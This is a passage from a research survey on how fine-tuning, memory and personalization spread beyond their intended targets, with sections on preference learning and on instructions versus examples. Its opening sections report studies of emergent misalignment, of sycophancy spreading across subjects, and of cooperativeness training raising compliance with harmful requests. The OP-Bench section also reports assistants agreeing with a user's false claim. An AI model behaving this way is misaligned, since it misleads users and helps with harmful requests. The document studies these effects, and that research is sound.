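In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues extend this reasoning to more complicated models. They prove that if the parameter changes needed to fit the new examples also affect other cases, training must change the model's answers to those cases by at least a certain amount. The result requires that training use few examples and move the parameters only slightly. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows.

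In the experiments, penalizing large changes made the parameters move less, but the side effects were still large where the overlap was large. The experiments used linear models and small neural networks, so they support the mechanism but do not show that it explains the bird names.

Training can also find adjustments other than the smallest one. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies simple networks in which a model's starting state determines the kind of solution further training reaches. Some starting states lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the change over many features. Others lead to the solution with the smallest sum of the weights' absolute values, which concentrates the change on a few. Suppose the manager feature counts double in the email system, so that the corrected email needs 2*m* + *d* +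 *s* = 3, where *m*, *d* and *s* are the changes to the three weights. The first kind of solution is *m* = 1, *d* = ½, *s* = ½, and the second is *m* = 1.5, *d* = 0, *s* = 0. Only the first affects a colleague's short email. Two models can therefore learn different rules from the same correction if they learned different things earlier.

### Predicting how far a change will spread

It would help to know in advance which other questions fine-tuning will affect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined models that had learned bad behaviour from narrow examples. It measured how far each test question was from the training questions, using the original model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Bad behaviour was less common on questions further from the training questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 settings.

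Awasthi and colleagues found that distance gave no such protection, and in some of their experiments side effects grew as the other cases moved further away. The two results are compatible, because Awasthi and colleagues measured distance between the raw inputs, while *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured it inside the model. Users can see only the inputs, and two questions that look unrelated to them may be close together inside the model.

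Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a regular relationship between the intended and the unintended effect. They fine-tuned five models on answers that showed an unwanted trait in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other subjects, such as do-it-yourself questions. The two rates followed roughly the same line in all five models:

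Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads. For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% in the trained subject corresponds to 31% elsewhere, and 84% corresponds to 54%.

Changing the usual training settings, such as the learning rate or the length of training, mostly raised or lowered the intended behaviour and the side effect together. Gentler training reduced the side effect mainly because the model learned less of the intended behaviour. For unsafe advice, however, training only the last three layers reduced the side effect relative to the intended behaviour. On medical and do-it-yourself questions, the slope of the side effect against the intended behaviour was 0.37, compared with 0.63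 when only the first three layers were trained.

This did not work for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. A model that learned sycophancy from legal questions was about as sycophantic on financial, security and sports questions, whichever layers the training changed. If ways of speaking generally spread like this, someone who wants agreement in one kind of conversation may get it in all of them.

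Hunter and colleagues tested a wider range of traits, using no more examples than one person could realistically provide. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in three models by putting eight examples in a prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, giving written instructions or using rewards. On average, the other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. Strengthening traits that sound harmless also had some side effects. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

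Running the same training on other models was the best way to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which saw descriptions of the experiment but not its results, reached only about 0.35. Estimates of how far bad behaviour spreads depend on the test used. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method overestimates the spread because it counts some answers that aren't evidence of it.

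Reading the examples is not a reliable check either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict a training set's side effect. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%.

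## How well do a few choices convey one person's taste?

A personalized system can learn something about a person's taste from a few choices, but less than its accuracy suggests, because most of that accuracy comes from preferences that people share. Systems also tend to apply a known preference to unrelated requests, or to keep applying it after the person has changed their mind.

### From choices to scores

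When a user sends one of two drafted replies, the simplest way to use the choice is to include both drafts in later prompts, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Another way is to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much the user would like them. The system can then write several answers and show the highest-scoring one, or use the scores to train the language model further. If the reward model also takes the user's past choices as input, it can score the same answer differently for different people.

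The Bradley-Terry formula is the usual way to connect scores with choices. The robots that asked people to compare two movements used a version of it, with scores based on features and weights. If answers A and B have the scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the probability that the user picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

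For example, a user who wants a dinner idea might give spicy food a weight of 2 and plant-based food a weight of 1, with each feature running from −1 to 1.

| Dish | Spicy | Plant-based | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli chicken | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Lentil soup | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The chicken leads by 0.5, so the user picks it 62% of the time. Even with the exact weights, a system would predict this choice correctly only 62% of the time.

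The system has to infer the weights from the choice. The chicken is 1 point spicier than the soup and 1.5 points less plant-based, so choosing it suggests that the weight for spicy food is more than 1.5 times the weight for plant-based food. That inequality holds for the user above, but also for someone who doesn't care about spice and wants meat, and for someone who dislikes spice but wants meat even more.

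Real systems often describe an answer with dozens or hundreds of numbers, each with its own weight. With 64 weights, the probabilities of ten choices depend on only ten linear combinations of the weights, so the weights can change in at least 54 independent ways without affecting those probabilities. To choose among weights that fit the choices equally well, the system needs a prior over the weights, which it usually learns from other users.

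### Predicting choices that people really made

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes out its reasoning. Given a new request and three of the user's earlier choices, the model describes what the user seems to want, turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The criteria depend on the request. When one user asked about music, the model gave the most weight to specific, useful suggestions. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for openness to several viewpoints.

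The main test used recorded choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The model being tested had to predict which answer the user had picked, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Earlier choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that three choices are enough to show a consistent pattern. However, the standard errors are around 2 points, and the study tested only one to four choices, so it provides little evidence about what 20 would add.

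A reward model of the same size, trained on many users' choices but given no information about the individual, reached 67.2%. The personalized model did worse than this with one or two choices and 5.5 points better with three. The lead shrank to 2.3 points for larger versions of both models, and was 2.1 points for the smaller models on PRISM, a dataset of 720 people's conversations that focuses on values and controversial topics. These datasets came from a benchmark that selected users whose choices looked suitable for personalization, so the lead may be smaller for users in general.

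Adding the preferences of similar users made little difference. The average of 16 scores the model generated for the user was right 73.9% of the time. Adding scores based on eight similar users raised this to 75.9%, but averaging 32 scores for the user alone did almost as well, at 75.6%. Scores based only on the eight similar users were right 66.9% of the time, about as often as the model that ignored individuals.

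Without this averaging, the model got 27% of the choices wrong on Chatbot Arena and 35% on PRISM. No system could have predicted all of them, because people don't always choose the same way between answers they like about equally. Nobody in these tests was given the same choice twice, so the results don't show how many of the errors were avoidable.

### Finding one good answer

It takes less information to find an answer that a person likes than to learn their taste. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which aims only to find an answer the user likes. When a user asks what to cook for dinner, for example, a language model writes 20 answers. UserAlign shows the user the answer it currently rates best and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that could still describe the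 user's taste. After the user picks one, UserAlign eliminates all the weights that contradict that choice.

UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as free of error. The user in the dinner example would pick the soup 38% of the time, and that one choice would rule out their true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear, stable preferences during a short session about a single task.

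In a test of the method with 960 Mechanical Turk workers, half followed their own taste and the other half played a role from a short description. Afterwards, the participants compared the answer the method selected with the language model's default answer. The table shows how often they preferred the selected answer. In the columns for random pairs, the system chose its comparisons at random.

| Task and number of comparisons | Own taste, UserAlign | Own taste, random pairs | Role, UserAlign | Role, random pairs |
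|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Food, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Images, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 81.5% |

A handful of choices clearly helped, since an answer drawn at random from the list beat the default only 42% to 47% of the time. For food, carefully chosen pairs also worked better than random ones. For people who followed their own taste in images, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and ten extra comparisons added only 2.6 points.

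Many participants had probably chosen the selected answer at least once by the end of a session, which may have made them favour it again. UserAlign also starts afresh with every question, so ten choices produce one dinner idea, and the experiment doesn't show whether those choices would help with a later question about dinner.

### Borrowing taste from earlier users

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) studied choices that should carry over to new requests. They asked 20 people to compare the same 600 pairs of app screens, all generated by language models. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All the participants had at least some study or work experience in interface design, so they may have had firmer opinions than most users.

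The system describes a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. Each earlier user starts with the same weight. After each choice the new user makes, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that the earlier user would have made that choice, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

If there are three earlier users, each starts with a weight of one third. The new user then chooses a dark screen over a light one. The first earlier user would have made that choice with a probability of 90%, and each of the other two with a probability of 20%. The first user's weight rises to 0.9 / 1.3, or 69%, and the others fall to 15% each. If the first user also likes crowded screens and the others like sparse ones, the system now predicts that the new user will like crowded screens, although that user has expressed no preference about layout.

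This inference is useful only if tastes in colour and layout are correlated. Peng and colleagues found that one preference gave only partial information about the others. For instance, two participants both liked images, but one cared more about readability and the other about polish.

To measure the benefit, the researchers treated each of the 20 people in turn as the new user. The system predicted 61.1% of that person's choices based only on the taste of the other 19 people, and 62.1% after seeing eight of them. The gain is about one more correct prediction in a test of 120 pairs.

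A second study with 12 new users gave a clearer result. Each user wrote a description of their taste and made eight choices. For each of 20 new requests, a language model then generated 16 screens from the description. Screens selected by the choice-based system won 60.4% of their comparisons. Those selected by a language model that read the description won 50.9%, and screens generated without any information about the user won 41.3%. The study did not test the system without the eight choices, so the system's success may come mostly from the taste of the earlier users, as the first experiment suggests.

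A prior of this kind fills the gaps with what is typical of the people who supplied it. The prediction is a weighted average of earlier users' choices, so if all of them preferred the light version of a login screen and of similar screens, no set of weights can produce a prediction that a new user wants the dark one. The system also selects its eight questions to identify which earlier users the new one resembles. A pair on which all the earlier users agree doesn't help distinguish between them, so the system has no reason to include it. It therefore won't detect a taste that none of the earlier users had.

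### Preferences applied where they don't belong

Once a system has stored a preference, it also has to determine when the preference is relevant. Using a preference in a request that doesn't call for it is over-personalization. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. The paper introduces a test called RPEval, for which a language model generated the requests and preferences, and human annotators checked the correct answers.

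In the basic test, models read one request and one preference and decided whether the preference should dominate the answer, play a part in it or be ignored. When the right decision was to ignore it, human annotators were correct in 86% of cases. The four models were correct in 6% to 38%, even though the prompt told them to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12%. When there were several preferences, annotators judged all of them correctly for 73% of requests, while the models did so for 2% to 6%.

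Feng and colleagues improved the results by having the model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied. For example, someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help with sleep. This resembles the pedagogical reasoning that other researchers have used to interpret examples. The method resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. On the harder cases in RPEval, however, only 24% of the model's replies handled all the preferences correctly even with this method.

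Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested assistants that store information from past conversations. They looked for three problems:

- **Irrelevance.** A software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and the assistant brings up programming.
- **Sycophancy.** Someone who works for an electric car company asks whether everyone should switch immediately, since electric cars produce no emissions "in all cases". The assistant agrees instead of correcting the claim.
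- **Repetition.** Someone who often talks about working from home asks several different questions about productivity and gets nearly the same answer each time.

Adding memory lowered the scores of all six models, by 26.2% to 61.1% depending on the model and the memory system. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory and between 40.5 and 56.0 with it. One cause was that the memory systems retrieved stored facts even when none were relevant to the question. The models also gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

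These percentages don't measure how often over-personalization happens in ordinary use. The users were simulated, and reviewers kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the answer without memory. About 60% of the candidate questions failed this review. A language model then scored irrelevance and sycophancy, and its scores correlated with human ratings at just under 0.7.

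### Preferences remembered but not used

Telling the models to filter out irrelevant memories raised their OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered their scores on a separate test of useful memory by up to 8.5%. An assistant that uses preferences more cautiously will sometimes leave out one that matters.

Such omissions can be dangerous. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

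The study tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users. For each preference, one question tested whether the system could recall it, and another described a situation in which the preference should have affected the answer. Even the best system acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. The rates were lowest for preferences related to health and therapy.

Recall depended heavily on how the user revealed the preference. The best system recalled 99.5% of the preferences that users stated directly, but no system recalled more than 56.1% of those that came up in passing during another task. This is a problem for specification by example, because an edited email or a chosen draft often reveals a preference only in passing.

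To find out where the process failed, the researchers took 722 cases in which Mem0, one of the memory systems, had recalled a preference but not acted on it. In 31% of them, the assistant answered properly once given the relevant part of the old conversation. In another 53%, it also needed a plain statement of the preference. In the remaining 16%, it ignored even a statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

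A language model judged whether each answer reflected the preference, and the preference was relevant in every test situation. An assistant that used every known preference in every answer could therefore score well on this test and very badly on RPEval.

### Preferences that have changed

A stored preference can also become doubtful or out of date. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a user who says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says they have come to enjoy something sweet. Recommending a bakery for its mushroom and Gruyère galette is good advice after the first remark. After the second, the assistant would be assuming, without saying so, that the user still wants only savoury food. After the third, it would be following an outdated preference. If the user had asked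 about train times instead, mentioning the galette would be over-personalization.

Dey and colleagues tested eight models on about 25,000 messages from simulated users in five languages. The table shows how often the models' replies took an acceptable approach, such as acting on a settled preference or checking a doubtful one. For the last column, the models only had to pick one of four ready-made replies, two of which were acceptable.

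| State of the preference | Models wrote the reply | Models picked a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Changed | 47.9% | 83.5% |

Overall scores for written replies ranged from 40% for Qwen3-8B to 73% for GPT-5.4. The models usually recognized a suitable reply but wrote one that simply acted on the old preference. Acting on the old preference was the main approach in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and in 52% when it had changed. Human annotators sorted the unacceptable replies by type. The most common error was over-personalization when the preference was settled (31% of errors), failing to ask when it was uncertain (39%), and relying on an outdated preference when it had changed (25%).

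Training worked better than improving the prompts. Adding examples of good replies to the prompt raised the score for changed preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for settled ones by 3.4, because the models became generally more cautious. Four smaller models averaged 55.5% after ordinary training on the task, and 65.5% when the training also rewarded them for connecting the state of the preference with the right kind of reply.

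People set the standard for an acceptable reply by comparing replies in 500 generated conversations. They chose the reply that acted directly on the user's preference 90% of the time when the preference was settled, 9% when it was uncertain and 6% when it had changed. But they were judging for an invented user, and a real user who only wants a quick lunch suggestion may have less patience for an assistant that checks first.

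### Real people and simulated users

The evidence about learning from choices comes mainly from real people, while the evidence about misused preferences comes mainly from simulations.

| Study | Whose preferences | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Real users | The users, through their recorded choices |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Crowdworkers, half of them playing a role | The same crowdworkers |
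| Peng and colleagues | People with some design experience | The same people |
| Feng and colleagues on RPEval | Generated preferences | Answers checked by people for the basic test, a language model for full replies |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated users | A language model, and a similarity measure for repetition |
| *Know It, Act on It* | Simulated users | A language model |
| Dey and colleagues | Simulated users | Language models, with people checking a sample |

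Simulated users are useful because researchers write down each one's preferences in advance. They can then check, more clearly than most real conversations allow, whether an assistant forgot a preference, misapplied it or missed a change to it.

But a simulated user with fixed preferences cannot show what happens when a person hasn't made up their mind, or forms a preference only after seeing the options. In the benchmark by Dey and colleagues, simulated users did change their minds, but on a schedule that listed the old preference, the new one and the session after which it applied. When Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their human participants to explain their choices on the most disputed pairs, the participants changed 7% of their answers, even though they could see what they had chosen before. Some also made conflicting choices on similar pairs, perhaps because they were thinking about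 layout in one case and colour in the other.

The crowdworkers who played a role followed a short written description, such as a 36-year-old who loves classic adventure games, so somebody had already put their preferences into words. After 20 comparisons, they preferred the image UserAlign had selected 90% of the time, compared with 82% for crowdworkers who followed their own taste. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that would be expected if real tastes are harder to identify than written ones.

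A simulated user also cannot show how much an error matters to the person who receives it. If a user's profile lists a taste for sweet things, a benchmark counts a recommendation for a savoury galette as wrong, but a real person with that taste might order it and enjoy it.

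## Do written instructions work better than examples?

Written instructions usually produce a useful system sooner, because one sentence can eliminate possible rules that dozens of examples would still allow. But people's instructions omit things that their examples would have shown, and people struggle to put fine distinctions into words. In several studies, combining the two worked better than using either alone.

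### Three ways to build the same filter

The most direct comparison is in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral and attracted many comments. Each participant labelled 100 real comments "Keep" or "Remove", and the researchers used these labels to test that person's own filters. Participants then built one filter with each of three methods, in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

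In the labelling system, participants marked more comments to train a simple classifier, which kept showing them the comments for which its predictions were least certain. In the rule system, they listed words that a comment had to contain or not contain, and the software suggested synonyms and caught spelling variants. In the prompt system, they described the unwanted comments in plain language, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 applied the description.

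After 15 minutes, the average accuracy of the three kinds of filter differed by less than half a percentage point. But the prompts caught many more of the unwanted comments. The table shows their lead in recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes, and in F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of removed comments that really were unwanted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

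| Time spent | Recall: lead over labels | Recall: lead over rules | F1: lead over labels | F1: lead over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19.0 points | 27.7 points | 15.9 points | 15.5 points |
| 10 minutes | 22.7 points | 27.0 points | 15.9 points | 13.3 points |
| 15 minutes | 20.5 points | 23.2 points | 14.1 points | 10.5 points |

Accuracy hides this difference because participants wanted to remove only about 35 of their 100 comments. Suppose one filter removes 28 comments, 14 of them correctly, and another removes 42, 21 of them correctly. Both classify 65 comments correctly, and so does a filter that removes nothing. But the first catches 40% of the unwanted comments and the second catches 60%.

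Prompts did best throughout, but most of their gains came early. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, while the rule and label filters kept improving slowly from a lower start. Participants had trouble raising precision with any of the methods. Narrowing their existing descriptions took more thought, and they tended to add new kinds of unwanted comments to their filters instead.

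The comparison does not isolate the effect of written instructions, because the methods also used different software. GPT-4 could already recognize insults and threats, whereas the classifier had to learn each person's filter from about a hundred labels. A current language model given the same labels might close much of the gap, but the study did not test this.

### When each method felt easiest

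Participants who recognized unwanted comments on sight but could not say what the comments had in common found labelling easiest. They also rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding than writing rules or prompts, even though they had to read more comments (133 on average, compared with 127 for rules and 53 for prompts). The extra reading is a drawback when many of the comments are abusive.

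Labelling frustrated people who already knew what they wanted. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find enough of them to label. Another worried that if the unwanted comments all happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove comments about Texas. Prompts suited these participants better because they could name a general category, such as hate speech. Rules worked best for a specific topic. One participant said they would use a short list of words to avoid all mention of a distressing event, such as a bombing that had affected them.

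Prompts were harder to use when the distinction was a matter of degree. GPT-4 often failed to separate mild insults from serious attacks, or real threats from comments that merely contained the word "shoot". Some participants responded by adding lists of banned words to their prompts. Others pasted in comments the filter had misclassified, and four people included more than five examples. This did not always work, and one participant complained that the filter still kept a comment they had pasted into the prompt.

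When participants ranked the three systems for use in real life, none ranked significantly higher than the others. One participant preferred seeing some unpleasant comments to ending up in an echo chamber, while another would happily lose harmless comments to avoid the bad ones. The high recall of prompts is an advantage only for the second person.

### What people show but do not say

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) shows in more detail what people leave out. In the study, 35 people saw eight sample layouts of red, green and blue blocks in a box. All eight followed the same 12 rules, which the participants did not see. Participants made eight layouts of their own that followed the patterns they had noticed, then described the patterns in plain words, and finally wrote them in a formal language for spatial relations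 that they had just learned.

An algorithm inferred rules from each participant's eight layouts. It kept a rule if all eight layouts satisfied it and the chance of random placement doing the same was below 5%. For example, if each layout has three blue blocks, a rule about blue blocks has to hold for 24 blocks. If a randomly placed block satisfies the rule half the time, all 24 would satisfy it by luck about once in 17 million tries, so the algorithm keeps the rule. If a random block satisfies it 90% of the time, the chance is about 8%, and the algorithm drops the rule.

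The table shows the share of participants whose layouts or descriptions contained each kind of rule.

| Rules | Inferred from layouts | Plain words | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is north or east of which | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Blocks of the same colour touch | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each block fits into a corner formed by walls or other blocks | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| The blocks are inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

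Only one person in 35 wrote that the blocks should go inside the box. Leaving this out is harmless if the reader would put the blocks in the box anyway, as a person looking at an open box probably would. Leaving out the corner rules is more serious, because a reader could easily get them wrong. Among the participants who wrote that the blocks were "clustering" around a corner, some always placed the blocks against the walls and others only placed them nearby.

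People also leave out useful information when they teach in conversation. In the experiment behind *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could chat with a learner named the most valuable objects, "pink circles", right away. They mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

Participants in the block study rated two new computer-generated layouts. They agreed that the layout based on rules inferred from demonstrations matched their own patterns, but disagreed that the layout based on their formal rules did. These ratings show that demonstrations worked better than an unfamiliar formal language. Cuellar and colleagues did not generate a layout from the plain descriptions, so the ratings do not show whether demonstrations would also work better than a description given to a capable reader.

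The task also favoured demonstrations, because participants had learned the patterns from layouts and could largely copy them. Someone packing their own groceries starts with a purpose, such as keeping the fruit from getting crushed, and can state it in one sentence. The table also counts only the rules the researchers intended. If someone always fills a box from the left out of habit, the algorithm may treat that habit as a rule too.

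### Faster, but less "helpful"

Even when examples save time, people may prefer to write instructions. In *Programming by Example: Efficient, but Not "Helpful"* (2018), Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues compared StriSynth, which writes scripts from examples, with PowerShell, an ordinary scripting language. They asked 27 IT professionals to do three small jobs with each tool, such as moving all the PNG images into a folder. Participants were faster on average with StriSynth, and the difference was statistically significant for two jobs. Yet they rated PowerShell as more helpful for all three.

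The participants did not know how long they had taken with each tool. The researchers also disguised the tools as "StriSynthA" and "StriSynthB", so that people would not favour the established product or try to please the inventors of the new one. The participants knew more about computers than most users, but ten of them had never used PowerShell, and StriSynth sped up the work of those ten the most.

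The questionnaire did not define "helpful", so the reason for the ratings is uncertain. Santolucito and colleagues suggest that people may have wrongly thought PowerShell was faster, or may have missed having familiar tools such as variables and loops. A related possibility is that they wanted control, because someone who writes a script can read it and change the line that is wrong, while someone who gives an example can only add another and see whether the result improves. Even with that control, one stray space in a command for deleting backup files can make it delete every file in the folder.

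### Letting a model write the instructions

Some systems turn users' examples into written instructions that the users can read and change. *BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, called "Build Your Own Classifier". In the study, 30 people used it to sort their own emails into important and unimportant.

Each user first wrote a short description of the two categories. They then went through ten emails, and the model asked three questions about each. For an email about a medical appointment, for example, it might ask whether other appointments were important too. The model then predicted a label and gave its reasoning, the user corrected any mistakes, and the model updated the description. GPT-3.5 handled this conversation, and GPT-4 sorted the new emails in the test.

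| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy on new emails |
|---|---|
| The user's own description | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarized | 71.0% |
| Also the labelled emails | 74.7% |
| Also the user's explanations of the labels | 74.7% |
| Also the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| Only the description written with the model | 90.0% |

About 64% of the emails in the study were unimportant, so the users' own descriptions did little better than marking every email unimportant. Users said the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

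The rise from 76.7% to 90.0% is harder to explain, because both versions used the same labels, explanations and answers, and the second only condensed them into a description. The GPT-4 of 2023 may have had trouble picking out what mattered from a long prompt, in which case current models would benefit less from the condensing. Participants also labelled the test emails after building the classifier, so answering the questions may have brought their idea of an important email closer to the description.

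Ten emails can't cover every situation either. Bohra and colleagues warn that the description will probably miss rare features that don't appear in the emails and that the user doesn't mention. Testing on only ten emails per person could easily fail to reveal such a gap.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets users steer the revisions themselves. The user writes a rough description and labels 20 comments. The system chooses these by having a language model classify each comment five times and picking those where its answers differ. The labels can reveal that the model applies a term differently than the user does, for example when deciding whether electric cars count as "technology products".

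The system then writes a description with separate criteria for what to catch and what to leave alone. When the filter makes a mistake, the user can explain what went wrong or choose from a list of common mistakes. The system suggests revisions that each add or edit a single criterion, and the user picks one.

In a laboratory study, 16 people steered three rounds of revision to a comment filter, then compared the result with one revised automatically from the same starting point. All 16 preferred steering, although they found it mentally demanding. They also thought it had improved their filters more, but both filters performed about equally well on 100 comments that each person had labelled. As with StriSynth, people's preference did not match the measured performance. They may have fixed the few mistakes they cared about most, which would hardly affect the overall score, or their own effort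 may have made the result seem better.

Ten YouTube creators then used the method for three weeks and made 41 filters. One thought he knew what he wanted until he started labelling comments and realized that he did not "have very clearly formed preferences". Creators wanted precise control over filters that removed comments from a public channel, but preferred an easier method when they were only looking for interesting comments to read.

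### What to show and what to state

Purposes are easier to state in written instructions than to show through examples, and so are categories that already have a name, such as hate speech. Instructions also make rare cases easier to specify, because the user doesn't have to find an example first. Examples are better suited to intuitive judgements and matters of degree, such as how harsh an insult has to be to count. They can also reveal habits and assumptions that the user would never think to mention.

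Many preferences have both parts. A user may be able to say which feature matters but only be able to show how much. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined the two in a driving simulator. When a driver steers away from some traffic cones, the car also leaves the centre of its lane, so the steering alone doesn't show which change the driver wanted. The system updates the weight of each feature as follows:

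new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the steering changed the feature, μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the driver's words, and σ² is the model's uncertainty about μ. Λ is how strongly the system favors the old weight. Λ is low for features the driver mentions and high for the rest.

Suppose the driver's steering increases the distance from the cones by 1 and reduces lane alignment by 1. If the driver says nothing, the system learns only from the steering and changes each weight by ΔΦ / Λ. With Λ = 1 for both features, the weights change by +1 and −1, so the car wrongly learns to avoid the centre of its lane. If the driver also says, "Stay away from the cones," Λ stays at 1 for the cones but might rise to 100 for the lane. With σ² = 1 for both features, and μ = 2 for the cones and 0 for the lane, the weights then change by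 +1.5 and about −0.01.

Fifteen non-experts taught a car a driving style that the researchers had shown them. The car learned the style more accurately from steering and words together than from either alone, and participants ranked the combination highest. In simulations, words alone worked almost as well as the combination, because the simulated drivers named what they wanted to avoid. Real people often said things like "move to the right lane", which describes the manoeuvre but not the reason for it.

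Words can also clarify a choice between two options. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, the system displayed preferences it had inferred, such as a love of emotional films, and the person could correct them. In experiments with 450 and 449 people, these corrections further improved predictions of later choices. Similarly, a user who picks chilli chicken over lentil soup could say that they wanted the spice and didn't care about the meat.

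Combining words and examples may not be enough for every preference. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,200 concepts. One language model labeled texts according to a written prompt, and another tried to reconstruct the prompt from the labels. This worked well for local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. It worked poorly for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", and the results suggested that larger models would not solve the problem. Adding examples to the prompt helped little. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly with one another on 76% of the concepts the models had trouble with, so a user may recognize the right comic voice immediately but have no reliable way to get it from a model.

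## Do users notice a wrong generalization?

Users often fail to notice a wrong generalization if it affects only a small share of cases. Most people check only a few results, and these tend to resemble the examples they gave, where the system is most likely to be right. Some users distrust such systems enough to stop using them, but general distrust doesn't help them identify which results are wrong.

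### How many checks it takes

Suppose a user fills in a column of 4,000 phone numbers from one example, and the rule the system learned is wrong for 2% of them, or 80 rows. The user then looks at *n* rows at random. Each row has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance of seeing no error at all is about

P(no error seen) = 0.98ⁿ

If a generalization is wrong in 2% of cases, the chance that a user sees no errors is 67% after 20 random checks and 36% after 50. It takes about 149 checks to bring that chance below 5%. The table gives the same figures for other error rates.

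| Share of cases the rule gets wrong | Chance that 20 checks miss every error | Chance that 50 checks miss every error | Checks needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 598 |

The number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. If 20 random checks find no errors, the user can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%.

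Finding a single error is valuable because correcting it can fix the rest. In an example from Excel Easy's *Flash Fill in Excel*, a user extracting numbers from a column types 130 as the first result. Flash Fill then returns only the digits after the point for decimal numbers. When the user changes one of those cells to 26.2, Excel corrects all the other decimals.

The formula holds only if the user recognizes every error they look at. But a 2 in place of 26.2 looks like an ordinary number unless the user compares it with the original cell. If a user recognizes half of the errors they see, a 2% error rate is as hard to detect as a 1% rate would be for someone who recognizes them all. A user who makes 20 checks then finds no errors 82% of the time, and needs about 299 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

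### Checks that resemble the examples

Random checks are better at finding errors than the checks most people make. The learned rule fits every example, so it is likely to be right about cases that share the examples' features, and most of its errors are in cases that look different. In the email example, all seven candidate rules agree about short emails from the manager that mention a deadline. A user who checks only emails like that won't find an error, even after 149 checks.

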